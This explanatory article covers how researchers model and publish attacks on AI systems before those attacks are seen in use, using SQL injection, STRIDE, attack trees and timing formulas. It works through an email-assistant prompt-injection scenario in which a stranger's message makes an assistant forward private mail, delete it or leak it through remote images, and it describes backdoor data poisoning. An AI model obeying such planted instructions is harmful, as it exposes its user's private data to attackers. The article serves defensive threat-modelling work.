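# Anticipating attacks on AI systems: how researchers model, demonstrate and publish them before they are used

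## Threat models, exploits and attacks not yet seen in use

Future threat research is the study of attacks on computer systems that no criminal or state has yet been seen using. A researcher thinks of an attack, works out what carrying it out would require, often builds a harmless version, and then has to decide whom to tell. Aycock and Maurushat, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, named the activity in *Future Threats* (2007), a paper for an anti-virus conference. They observed that such research was already a fixture of computer security, yet hardly anyone had examined the idea itself. AI security researchers now do a good deal of it. Most of their vocabulary comes from ordinary software, where the terms are easier to learn.

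### The terms, on one example

When a customer types a product name into an online shop's search box, the shop's program inserts those words into a command written in SQL, a language programs use to communicate with databases. If the program pastes the words directly into the command, a visitor can type something that the database treats as part of the command, and the database may return the customer list instead of the product's price. This is called SQL injection. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, in *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), trace it to developers who mix database queries with user-supplied data and fail to treat that data as potentially malicious. An attacker can use SQL injection to steal the data, tamper with it, delete it or make it unavailable.

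The careless pasting is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in a particular system that lets someone break its security. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of such flaws, defines the term more broadly in *Vulnerability*, as any set of conditions or behaviours that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Programming errors, configuration choices and unexpected interactions between systems can all cause one. The broader definition suits AI systems because their vulnerabilities may not come from a faulty line of code.

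The *exploit* is the text the visitor types to take advantage of the flaw. A *proof of concept* is a demonstration, usually harmless, that an attack works under stated conditions. A researcher could produce one by setting up a copy of the shop, filling it with invented customers and retrieving the list of them. CISA, in *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, uses the phrase more narrowly, for code that would allow exploitation if someone ran it. Researchers and vendors routinely share such code so that the vendor can see the problem and develop a patch.

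An attack is *in the wild* when real attackers use it against real targets. CISA needs a firm rule here, because it keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited in the wild, and federal agencies must fix whatever it lists. The rule asks for reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without its owner's permission. Failed attempts count, including attempts against a honeypot, a decoy machine that defenders set up to attract intruders. Scanning a network for weak machines does not count, and neither does security research or a proof of concept. A public proof of concept can make exploitation more likely, CISA grants, but it does not show that exploitation has happened or will happen. So the shop's flaw could be public and fully explained, with a live demonstration on a conference stage, and still not be in the wild. (CISA framed its rule around malicious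 code. That fits the shop well and some attacks on AI systems rather less well, since a sentence of plain English can serve as the exploit.)

The last basic term is *threat model*, and the others depend on it. A threat model states what the defender wants to protect and from whom, and what that attacker wants, knows, can reach and has the resources to do. The shop might want to protect its customers' addresses and card numbers from a thief who wants to sell them, has never seen the shop's source code, can reach only the public web pages, and will spend a few days on the job before trying another shop. Changing one of these details changes the conclusions. A dismissed employee who remembers how the database is laid out needs far less time. If only two trusted clerks can reach the search page, the same vulnerability is still there but matters much less.

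Without a threat model, people tend to confuse what an attacker could break with what anyone will attack. In *Security Coming of Age*, an opinion piece, the security researcher Zanero (2023) writes that attacks on cars are few apart from theft, even though researchers seem able to break everything in them and manufacturers can fix little of it soon. An attacker might want to interfere with a car's safe operation, extract personal data from it or steal it, but Zanero could find attackers who go after the general public only for theft. He expected attacks on safety to become an issue once fleets of autonomous vehicles were on the roads.

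Zanero's other case is ADS-B, a protocol that aircraft use to broadcast their position. Its messages are neither encrypted nor signed, so an outsider can forge them. But aircrews and controllers work within layers of non-digital safeguards, and the possible impact shrinks once an analyst counts everything a successful attack would require. Zanero also blames a failure of threat modelling for every major security problem and every overhyped announcement he has met in 25 years. This is one practitioner's judgment, and he offers no tally to support it, but the two cases are convincing enough without it.

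### One bug, or a class of attack

A researcher who finds the shop's flaw knows whom to tell, either the shop or whoever wrote its software. They can check the claim in an afternoon and fix the program, and the researcher can withhold the details until the fix is released.

Now suppose the researcher notices that any program that pastes user input into a database command will fail in the same way. That is an *attack class*, a family of attacks that share one underlying weakness, so fixing a single system does not end it. The security industry keeps separate registers for vulnerabilities in particular products, which get CVE numbers (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), and for kinds of weakness, which get CWE numbers (Common Weakness Enumeration). SQL injection is CWE-89. To end the whole class, developers have to stop mixing commands and data. They can do that with prepared statements,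 in which the programmer fixes the command in advance and passes the user's input separately, so the database handles it only as data. Some developers try to filter out suspicious input instead, but CISA and the FBI consider this method brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often possible to bypass.

SQL injection was once an attack that few people used. Jeff Forristal, writing as Rain Forrest Puppy, published the first public discussion of it in 1998, according to eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (2013). His article appeared in the hackers' magazine Phrack on Christmas Day. Eleven years later Tom Cross, a manager at IBM's security research group, said in eWeek's *An Unpleasant Anniversary* (2009) that computer criminals had worked out how to use the method broadly only in the previous 12 to 18 months. A few attackers may well have started much earlier, but if Cross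 was about right, defenders had most of a decade before broad use began.

Developers had early warning of SQL injection and a known remedy, but they kept writing the flaw into new products. MySQL, a widely used database, introduced prepared statements in 2004, some four years before the broad use that Cross described. In 2023 attackers still found an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a commercial file-transfer product, and took data from thousands of its corporate clients. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and FBI Urge Renewed Effort to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* puts the Clop ransomware gang's presumed takings at up to $100 million.

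Whoever describes an attack class that nobody yet uses is also making a different sort of claim from the author of a bug report. The bug report concerns a product that fails today. The description of an unused class is partly a forecast: many systems share the weakness, or soon will, and some attacker will one day find it worth the trouble. Forecasts can miss. Aycock and Maurushat drew up the possible combinations of what a researcher does with a predicted threat and what an adversary then does. In about half of them nothing follows, because the adversary never uses the threat or the researcher predicted it incorrectly. (They were counting combinations, which says nothing about how often each occurs.)

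Aycock and Maurushat also separated threats by how soon adversaries could use them. An adversary could use a near-term threat at once, with little or no effort. In their example, from Aycock's work on spam, a criminal who controls other people's computers can already read the email saved on them and could use it to compose more convincing spam automatically. A long-term threat needs resources that adversaries do not generally have yet, such as the computing power of a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) with a million members, which was atypical in 2007. Researchers do not own massive botnets either, so nobody could test this threat at full size. Aycock and Maurushat therefore allowed for purely theoretical research as well as practical research, in which the researcher implements and tests the threat.

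### Four attack classes on AI systems

AI systems have the weaknesses of ordinary software and some of their own. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, attributes the additional weaknesses to the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. Four classes recur throughout the literature on predicted attacks.

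An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misjudge it. Vassilev and colleagues cite stop signs that vision systems misclassified as speed-limit signs, and people whose glasses made a system misidentify them.

In *data poisoning*, an attacker changes how a model behaves by planting material in its training data. In one variety, backdoor poisoning, the model behaves normally unless an input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

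In *model extraction*, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to reconstruct its behaviour or its parameters, the numbers set during training. The attacker may not need to break in, since they can use the same interface as any customer.

*Indirect prompt injection* means planting instructions in content that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the system follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. As with SQL injection, commands and data arrive mixed together. The attack can do more harm when the system is an AI agent, in which a language model takes actions through tools such as a browser or a mailbox.

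The boundaries between classes of attack are partly a matter of convenience. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks first by the type of AI system and then by the attacker's goal, so model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model itself, appears under three separate identifiers. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) object to this repetition in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, and instead sort attacks by technical method into eleven types. Their arrangement is more useful for anyone who hopes to end a whole class of attacks with one design change, because attacks that share a method are more likely to share a remedy.

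Vassilev and colleagues also write that researchers and others have demonstrated attacks on machine learning "under real-world conditions". Under CISA's rule, such demonstrations do not count as attacks in the wild. A researcher who puts stickers on a stop sign and films a camera misreading it has a proof of concept, even if the sign is on a real street.

### Cryptographers and virus hunters

The habit of studying attacks in the open is older than computers. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second, which became famous, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. He meant the secrecy of the tables, codebooks and apparatus. The key, which the correspondents choose and can change, stays secret.

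His reasons were practical. The French army of his day relied on a codebook. If many officers carried copies, the enemy might capture one in any engagement, so in practice only commanders-in-chief could use ciphers. He urged the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly, cadets could describe to anyone, and neighbouring countries could copy. He conceded that no such system could be mathematically unbreakable, but he thought it could be unbreakable for practical purposes.

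Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, gives the modern form of the principle, which is that the security of a cryptosystem must depend only on the choice of its keys, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put it more briefly as "the enemy knows the system". For the online shop, this means building a search box that is safe even if the thief has read the source code.

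Kerckhoffs's principle tells designers what to assume, but it doesn't require anyone to publish anything. Kerckhoffs himself also exposed weaknesses in ciphers that his own side was using. He complained that professors were recommending wartime systems that a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve within an hour. He described a coded dispatch that reached the ministry one Sunday, when the official who held the key was away, and a staff officer broke it without the key in a few hours. Kerckhoffs did not think that publicizing these weaknesses made him a bad citizen, since foreign enemies could exploit them all too easily. In the same article, he promised a new procedure for breaking some of the ciphers then most in use.

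Cryptographers took time to accept open publication. Aycock and Maurushat relay the computer scientist Dennis Ritchie's account that the US National Security Agency encouraged him and his colleagues not to publish a 1978 paper in a journal. By the 2000s, cryptographers trusted an algorithm only after it had survived public attack, and they looked for breaks in deployed algorithms even when no one knew a fix. Xiaoyun Wang received a standing ovation at the 2004 CRYPTO conference after presenting attacks on the widely used MD5 and several other hash functions, which condense a file into a short fingerprint.

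Anti-virus researchers have criticized colleagues for work on new attacks. Aycock and Maurushat describe four such episodes, with the names changed, including these three. "Bob" explored new attacks on an up-and-coming platform, and audience members criticized him for giving attackers ideas. "Dave" showed that some research from outside security had malicious uses, and the first question after his talk was why he was publishing this: "Aren't you just giving the virus writers ideas?" "Alice" presented a largely theoretical paper and drew harsh criticism merely for having created new malware variants inside a secure laboratory. Yet an anti-virus code of conduct expressly allowed members to write such malware for internal research if they kept it under strict control and never published it.

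Four anecdotes are too few to establish what a profession thinks, and the two authors were hardly neutral, since they hold that researchers who keep quiet about a predicted threat leave users exposed to it. But they had witnessed or corroborated each episode, and they could compare these episodes with the applied security conferences, where a 2002 paper on building better worms (programs that spread between machines on their own) had already been cited more than 500 times.

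Aycock and Maurushat also held Kerckhoffs up to the anti-virus community as an example, but the comparison is looser than they allow. Kerckhoffs asked defenders to assume that the enemy knows the defence, whereas a virus hunter who objects to a conference talk is worried about an attack that the enemy may not have thought of. Aycock and Maurushat did find the hostility understandable in people who face live threats every day. They also suggested that anti-virus companies may have feared that disclosing too much would hurt their competitive position, or that the field may have been at the stage cryptography had reached some decades before.

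## How a threat model is built for an attack that does not exist

Researchers who study attacks that have not yet been used often have to reason about unfinished products. Software companies have long done something similar. In *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) asked every Microsoft product team to look for threats during design, working from the design alone, and to search the implementation for vulnerabilities afterwards. They defined a threat as any potential occurrence, malicious or not, that could have an undesirable effect on the system's resources, so a team could list threats before writing any code.

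An attack on an email assistant is a good example because Willison (2023) described it when hardly anyone had such an assistant. In *Prompt injection*, a post on his programming blog, he supposed that a language model could read a user's email and act on it. He asked what it would do if a stranger's message told it to forward the three most interesting recent emails to the stranger, delete them, and then delete the message too. The Decoder's *ChatGPT could quickly become the weak link in cybersecurity* discusses this question alongside a prototype from the previous month, an assistant that could search, summarize and reply to email. Turning Willison's question into a full threat model takes five steps.

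### The five steps

The modeller begins by describing the system as people are likely to use it in the future. In the mail assistant's case, anyone can send a message to the user's mailbox. When the user asks for something, a program gathers the relevant messages and combines them with the developer's instructions and the user's request into one text. The model generates an answer from this text, and the program converts parts of the answer into actions, such as a search, a reply or a deletion.

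Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to model the system as it actually operates, because design documents simplify. Nobody can observe how a future system operates, so the modeller has to write down guesses and, where a guess matters, model more than one version. In one version, an assistant might only draft replies, while in another it sends them without asking. These assumptions can change how severe a threat appears. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, scores an attack that wastes a model's resources as more severe when the attacker is assumed to need no special privileges.

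The next step is to list the assets worth protecting and the places where untrusted input enters. Microsoft recommends identifying assets before thinking about attacks, and it includes abstract ones, such as the integrity of an agent's instructions and actions. A mailbox holds private correspondence and receives password-reset links for the user's other accounts, and the assistant can write in the user's name. Untrusted input arrives in every message's body, subject line and attachments, and in the display name the sender chooses. The vendor might also retrain the model on users' mail, so training data belongs on the list. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) adds that an attacker can work through the training process itself, or through the validation developers do afterwards.

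The attacker in a threat model needs a goal, some knowledge, some access and a budget. Willison's stranger wants to read the victim's mail, knows that the victim uses an assistant, and can guess roughly how it handles requests. Like anyone, the stranger can send the victim an email, and each attempt costs almost nothing. Other attacks require a richer attacker. Cakar, a student who wrote up a Harvard seminar on AI security, summarizes a RAND Corporation report on the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. RAND sorted attackers into five levels, from amateurs like Willison's stranger to well-resourced states, and estimated how feasible about 38 kinds of attack would be for each level.

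Then the modeller lists the *preconditions*, which must be true of the system, the attacker or the market before the attack is practical, and marks the ones that are missing. The mail attack has three technical preconditions. The model must follow instructions it finds in messages, be able to read private data, and be able to send data out. Models already followed planted instructions in April 2023. Willison's example was a program that asks a model to translate a user's text into French, when the text contains an instruction to do something else. A prototype could read a mailbox and send replies. The missing precondition was a large enough market, since a thief gains little by writing to a million people if only a handful of them use an assistant.

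The attacker's goal determines which preconditions matter. An attacker who only wants to destroy the victim's email needs an assistant that can delete messages, but does not need one that can send them.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, later turned almost the same list into a general warning about tools that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. His list includes exposure to untrusted content, whereas the mail threat model includes the AI model's obedience to instructions in that content. Researchers can see exposure in an assistant's design, but they have to test for obedience, and the result may change with the next version of the model. A forecast should therefore list both.

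Finally, the modeller states what observations would show the threat model to be wrong. For example, testers who know the defences and try hard might repeatedly fail to make the assistant act on text in a message. Vendors might only ever sell assistants that draft mail without sending it. Or millions of people might use assistants that send mail on their own, for years, while thieves keep using fake login pages because those make more money. That last outcome would refute only the claim that anyone would use the attack, not the technical claims, so it helps to write down the two kinds of claim separately.

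Ordinary threat modelling mostly doesn't need the last two steps. *Threat Modeling in the Age of AI* (2024) quotes four questions from a manifesto that practitioners use: what the team is working on, what could go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the work was good enough. A team with a finished product can answer the final question by examining the product, but someone modelling a future attack has nothing to examine yet, so they must say in advance what would count as a mistake.

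### STRIDE

Kohnfelder and Garg devised STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat, to help security engineers work out what could go wrong. The letters stand for spoofing of identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action when nobody can prove it happened), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have).

*Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes a version in which the engineer diagrams how data flows between outside parties, processes and data stores, then checks each of these elements, and each flow, against the list. For a data store, for example, the engineer checks for information disclosure. Shostack thinks non-experts can use the method. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* acknowledges that the categories overlap, since someone who gains extra privileges can then tamper with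 data. The overlap does little harm if the aim is to find threats rather than classify them neatly.

Willison's stranger is hard to place on the list. The message may carry the stranger's real address, in which case there is no spoofing, and the stranger has tampered with nothing. Private information does get out, but that category describes only the result, not how it happens. Elevation of privilege is the closest fit. Kohnfelder and Garg's examples of it include "running untrusted data as native code in a trusted process". They meant the buffer overrun, in which an overlong input spills into memory that the computer then treats as part of the program.

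The resemblance is close, but an engineer in 1999 knew where code was supposed to end and data to begin, and could look for places where a program mixed the two. AI systems, as Microsoft points out, take in conversation and instructions as a single stream, so the diagram has no boundary between them for an engineer to inspect.

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tried three AI-specific methods on a real system similar to the mail assistant. It belongs to a small company, reads customers' emails and attachments, and writes market reports. The method based on STRIDE found no prompt injection, while the other two found it in all four of the AI-aided processes studied. One member of the company's team called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". None of the three methods identified excessive agency, the risk of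 giving a model too much power to act.

This was a single system, and the researchers had to use their own judgment to match threats to entries on a standard list of ten, so the result doesn't show how often STRIDE fails. Still, a STRIDE-based method adapted to AI in 2024 missed an attack on a system that reads email, even though Willison had described that attack for email the year before.

Systems that learn pose a different difficulty, because an attacker can alter their training data before it reaches the developers. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, tell Microsoft's reviewers to assume that both the training data and its supplier have been compromised. In their example, a company trains a model on oil-futures data from a trusted website, but an intruder has broken into the website by SQL injection and altered the data. In STRIDE's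 terms this is ordinary tampering, but it happens on someone else's computer, possibly long before the harm, and the company's engineers may not have included that computer in their diagram.

On the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack objected that some of these new questions, such as whether a team trains on users' input, amount to asking whether the team drew the training data on its diagram. He has a point, since a complete diagram would show where the tampering can happen, but it would not show what the altered data does to the finished model, because nobody wrote that model's behaviour down as rules. The diagram may also need a loop, as in the system Kiribuchi and colleagues assume, where data from daily operation flows back into further training. A hostile email could then do damage when the assistant reads it and again when the vendor trains on it.

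One remedy is a longer checklist. *ASTRIDE* (2025), which presents an automated threat-modelling tool for AI agents, adds AI-specific threats to STRIDE. That should help the next team find prompt injection. But somebody has to think of an attack before anyone can add it to a checklist, so a longer one helps least with attacks nobody has described yet.

### Attack trees

In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) puts the attacker's goal, such as opening a safe, at the top of a tree. Under it he puts the ways to achieve that goal, then the ways to achieve each of those, and so on. At an OR node the branches are alternatives, so a burglar can pick the lock, learn the combination or cut the safe open. At an AND node every branch has to succeed. To overhear the combination, for example, the burglar must listen in on a conversation and also get the owner to say the number.

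The analyst gives each of the lowest entries a value and works upwards. If the values are costs, the rules are:

- The cost of an OR node is the cost of its cheapest branch.
- The cost of an AND node is the sum of the costs of its branches.

An impossible step can be treated as infinitely expensive. The defender can therefore block an AND node by making any one of its branches impossible, but has to block every branch of an OR node. In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cheapest attack costs only $60,000, because the burglar can hire thugs to make threats instead.

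The goal at the top of the mail assistant's attack tree is to read the victim's private mail. The attacker can go through the assistant or bypass it, for instance by stealing the victim's password. The route through the assistant is an AND node with three preconditions: the model obeys the stranger's message, it can read private mail while doing so, and it can send data out. Sending data out is an OR node, since the assistant could forward mail to a new address, include private text in a reply to the stranger, or load an image from the stranger's server using a web address that contains the text.

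Developers can defend against the obedience branch, in which the model follows commands in messages, by filtering suspicious messages, training the model to ignore such commands, or marking outside text as untrusted. These measures make the attack harder, but they prevent it entirely only if they never fail. Marginal Revolution's *The game theory of prompt injections* (2023) reproduces a passage in which Willison says he expects AI-based filters not to work.

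The vendor could instead limit the assistant to the stranger's message while it handles that message. This removes the reading branch, as long as nothing from the message carries over into later tasks. However, the assistant can then no longer answer a stranger by looking up what the user said last June.

If the vendor removes the assistant's ability to send email, an attacker can no longer leak mail through forwards and replies but can still leak it through remote images, so the vendor must block those too. Asking the user to approve each outgoing message also leaves remote images open, and it works only if users read what they approve. None of these measures stops someone who steals the password. Once stealing the password is easier than attacking the assistant, securing the assistant further does little to keep the mail private.

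Schneier admitted that an analyst may forget an attack. He recommended giving the tree to someone else to extend, and repeating this for months if necessary. But a group that had never thought of an email as a possible command would still have left out the whole route through the assistant, and calculations on the remaining branches would not have revealed the gap.

Obedience is also hard to mark as possible or impossible, because a language model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions. The analyst has to give it a probability instead, which Schneier's trees allow. The attacker can also try more than once. If each message succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, at least one of *n* messages succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1 per cent, an attacker who sends 300 messages has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at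 least once. Retraining can change *p*, so the analyst has to measure it again for each new version.

Engineers can use the two methods together. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) first applies STRIDE to every element of a healthcare assistant and treats each flow across the assistant's eight security boundaries as a possible attack route. It then builds attack-defence trees from the resulting list of threats.

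### Agents that plan with a world model

*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) models attacks on AI agents that rely on a *world model*, which is a model trained to predict what an action will do to its surroundings. To the best of the researchers' knowledge, no such agent is publicly available yet, but two world models that simulate a computer's command line are, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model. Before running a command, an agent could use a world model to predict what the command would print and whether it would succeed, and go ahead only if the prediction looked harmless.

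In this threat model, the attacker supplies the agent's input and wants the world model's prediction to differ from what happens. Imgrund and colleagues illustrate this with a clean-up script that reads a folder's location from a setting on the machine and deletes the folder's contents. The world model predicts that the setting points to the project's own files, as it would on a common automated build service. On the agent's machine the setting does not exist, so the script deletes system programs.

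The researchers identify seven causes of wrong forecasts and consider four of them fundamental. Because of Alan Turing's halting problem, no method can work out how long every possible program will run. Some programs depend on chance, such as which of several processes finishes first. A world model will also lack some details of the machine's configuration, and it cannot know the current state of outside networks and devices. The other three causes are very long outputs, misleading names in code, and prompt injection. They come from the underlying language models, and developers could in principle fix them. The distinction matters for prediction because the fundamental causes should also affect world models that nobody has built yet.

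To test the idea, Imgrund and colleagues had a free language model write 700 short scripts, 100 for each cause. They ran the scripts in an isolated environment and compared the results with the forecasts. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the exact output of 48 per cent of the scripts, and Meta's model 23 per cent. Qwen-AgentWorld did worst on scripts that depended on the outside environment, getting 5 per cent right. The paper's headline figure, a success rate of up to 95 per cent for attackers, appears to come from this result.

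Prompt injection worked less well than expected, though experience with ordinary language models would have put it near the top of the list of threats. Qwen-AgentWorld still predicted 96 per cent of those outputs correctly. Meta's model predicted only 55 per cent, though that was its highest score in any category. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that a model trained to simulate commands may concentrate on the parts of a script that affect the outcome. In their example, they planted the instruction in a comment, and comments have almost no effect on the outcome.

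These results show that world models make wrong forecasts, but they do not demonstrate an attack. The abstract refers to mispredictions "in agentic pipelines", but the experiment included no agent that acted on a forecast and did harm. Many of the errors would be harmless in practice, such as a wrong guess at the current time. Even on scripts that depended on the outside environment, Qwen-AgentWorld correctly predicted the exit code, the number a program returns to report success or failure, 87 per cent of the time. The threat model also omits how the attacker's commands reach the agent, because this depends on the application. And a fundamental limit on forecasting does not necessarily leave the product open to attack. Imgrund and colleagues recommend caps on running time and memory, which would contain a runaway script even after a bad forecast, although stopping a program halfway can cause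 other problems.

The researchers released the 700 scripts and the code for generating, running and scoring them. They deliberately did not publish a complete attack on an agent that uses a world model, and do not say whether they built one. An attacker would still have to find a suitable weakness and develop a working attack on a particular product.

### The objection that this is speculation

At the Harvard seminar that Cakar wrote up, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described his own field, adversarial machine learning, as the art of inventing attackers in order to publish papers on problems nobody has. He added that this was true "in the past", because companies now deploy these models everywhere. A sceptic could argue that research on agents nobody can buy is again about problems nobody has, and that a researcher who chooses the system, the attacker and the preconditions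 is very likely to find a threat.

In *Security Coming of Age*, Zanero argues that failed threat modelling lies behind both real security problems and overhyped ones. He thinks his profession's incentives favour hype, because researchers love a practical demonstration and conferences reward work on attacks more than work on defence. He also thinks security experts confuse means with ends. He cares far less about how someone might take over one industrial controller than about whether the electricity grid could fail catastrophically. If engineers can design the grid to prevent that, he thinks the controller hardly matters. He wants people who know the setting, such as pilots and air traffic controllers for an attack on aviation, to help build the threat model.

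But the same argument is also a reason not to ignore threats that have not arrived. Zanero recommends a realistic and complete model, and he wants autonomous cars to be secure by the time they are ready for the road, so somebody has to model the attacks on them early. A model of a system that does not exist cannot be complete, but a researcher can make it more realistic by testing whatever is testable today and claiming only what the test measured. It also helps to ask whether the attacker has an easier way to reach the same goal.

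By these standards *False Prophets* is strong on testing. The researchers measured two existing world models, and anyone can run the same scripts on later ones. They are less careful about the missing precondition, because they mention only in an appendix that no public agent of this kind exists, while the abstract describes vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit "in terminal-based agents". They also don't say what would make them withdraw the prediction. One possible reason is that developers will keep testing commands in virtual machines, which the paper describes as more reliable than world models. The attack has nothing to exploit unless agents come to depend on the models' forecasts.

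Microsoft's guidance conflicts with part of this discipline. Microsoft tells teams to set priorities by impact, and warns that multiplying a high impact by a low likelihood often creates false comfort. This is sensible for a product used all over the world, where a one-in-a-million event may happen thousands of times a day. It is much less useful for a product that nobody sells, because a researcher can imagine a catastrophe for almost any design. The preconditions an attack still lacks are a better guide for such products. An attack that needs only one more product launch to become practical deserves attention before one that still needs several inventions.

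## Estimating when an attack will become practical

A list of missing preconditions shows what an attacker is waiting for. Defenders also need to know roughly how long the wait will be, because protections take time to build. The *lead time* of a defence is the time defenders need to design, test and deploy it. They have to start while attackers are still at least that far from adopting the attack. If redesigning the mail assistant would take two years and thieves will be ready in three, the vendor can wait one year before starting. If it waits two, its customers will be unprotected for a year.

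Researchers often look two to five years ahead, mainly because they know enough about the systems of that period to model them, and engineers still have time to change them. If an attack is six months away, there is no time to redesign anything, so a warning mostly helps the people who write emergency fixes. An attack fifteen years away probably depends on products that nobody can describe yet.

### Mosca's inequality

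Cryptographers have a formula for a harder version of this problem. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on methods that a large enough quantum computer could break. Nobody is known to have built one that large, but an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and keep them until somebody does. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, therefore compared three periods:

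- *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret.
- *y* is the number of years it will take to migrate to encryption that resists quantum computers.
- *z* is the number of years until a computer can break the old encryption.

If *x* + *y* > *z*, an eavesdropper will be able to read some of the data while it still matters.

Suppose *x* is 10, *y* is 7 and *z* is 12. The organisation sends its last message under the old encryption in year 7, and that message must stay secret until year 17. The computer arrives in year 12, which leaves the message exposed for five years. A message sent in year 4 is exposed for only two years, and one sent in year 1 is safe because it only has to stay secret until year 11. To avoid any exposure, the organisation would have to finish migrating by year 2, so it should have started five years ago.

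An organisation can decide *x* and its engineers can estimate *y*, but *z* is largely a guess. The inequality still shows what a migration plan assumes about *z*. In March 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to work out by 2028 what they need to migrate, to move their most important systems by 2031 and to finish by 2035. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed in November 2024 to discourage the weaker of the vulnerable methods after 2030 and to disallow all of them after 2035. An organisation that finishes in 2035, and still has data that must stay secret for ten years, is assuming that no such computer will exist before 2045.

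### AI systems with the same problem

Data poisoning can work in much the same way. If an attacker has already planted material in web pages that developers use for training, learning to screen it out protects only the models trained from then on. Any backdoor in an older model remains for as long as people use that model. Here *x* is how long a model stays in service after training, *y* is the time developers need to introduce screening, and *z* is the time until the attacker can profit from the backdoor. The comparison with encryption is imperfect because a developer can retire a poisoned model early, but nobody can take back a message an eavesdropper has recorded.

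Retiring a vulnerable model is much harder when its developer has released the weights for anyone to download. The developer can publish a corrected version, but people with old copies may keep using them or build other products on them. A car's vision system is similarly hard to replace if the fix requires a new sensor, because cars stay on the road for many years.

The mail assistant is an easier case, provided the vendor runs it on its own servers. Once the vendor installs a working defence there, every user has it, so *x* is close to zero and the vendor only has to compare *y* with *z*. (The defence can't recover mail that a thief has already taken.)

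### Putting dates on preconditions

To estimate *z* for an attack on an AI system, a forecaster can take each precondition that has not yet been met, choose an observable sign that would show it had been, and estimate the probability that the sign will appear by a fixed date. For example, sales figures might show whether enough people use mail assistants, and repeated tests of new models can show whether they still obey planted instructions. The forecast needs a date because a prediction that an attack will become practical at some point can never be proved wrong.

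For the mail attack, a forecaster might give these chances for two years from now, all of them invented for illustration:

- Models still obey instructions in a stranger's email: 0.9.
- Many people use assistants that send mail without asking: 0.6.
- Thieves find the attack more profitable than fake login pages: 0.5.

If the three are independent, the chance that all hold is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27. But they probably aren't, because thieves are more likely to make money from the attack if many people use such assistants. Suppose the chance of profit is 0.75 if assistants are popular and 0.125 if they are not. The overall chance of profit is still 0.5, but the chance that all three hold is now 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.75, or about 0.41.

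Correlation can also make the joint probability lower than the product. If models keep obeying strangers, vendors may decide not to let assistants send mail on their own. The three separate estimates are compatible with any joint probability from 0 to 0.5, so multiplying them gives an answer that looks far more precise than it is. The forecaster should instead estimate each probability assuming the earlier preconditions have been met.

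Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's preconditions as if they were independent is more misleading when the list is long. Ten probabilities of 0.8 multiply to about 0.11, which sounds reassuring even if one successful commercial product would bring most of the preconditions about together. The calculation also covers only one route to the attacker's goal.

### What attackers can do and what they bother to do

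Aycock and Maurushat classified threats as near-term or long-term based only on what adversaries have the capacity to do. They chose capacity because researchers can know it with fair confidence, but generally cannot know whether an adversary took an idea from a publication. They saw near-term threats as an imminent danger to users, and long-term threats as a remote one that researchers could consider "without immediate harm".

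Most attacks in this field lie between these two extremes. The scheme also leaves out how long defenders need to prepare. Aycock and Maurushat assumed that defenders could respond to a threat, which they tested by asking whether anti-virus software could stop it, perhaps after minor adjustments. Anti-virus companies can update millions of machines quickly, so they can wait to deal with a remote threat. Encryption can't be replaced that quickly, so a quantum computer that could break it may require urgent work now, even if the threat is remote.

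Capacity also says little about when attackers will act. Allodi, Massacci and Williams, in *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, treat the attacker as someone for whom effort is costly. Writing a new exploit requires a large payment up front, while an old one keeps earning money from every machine whose owner has not patched it. In their simplest model, which considers a single update, the attacker puts off the new exploit indefinitely if

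*C* / (*rN*) > *δ* / (*λ* + *δ*) × Δ*θ*

Here *C* is the cost of the new exploit, *r* the average revenue from a machine, *N* the number of machines and Δ*θ* the extra share of machines the new exploit would reach. Patches and anti-virus updates remove vulnerable machines at rate *λ*, and *δ* measures how heavily the attacker discounts future income. If the attacker already has an exploit for the same version of a program, Δ*θ* is zero, so a new exploit is worth adding only if it costs almost nothing.

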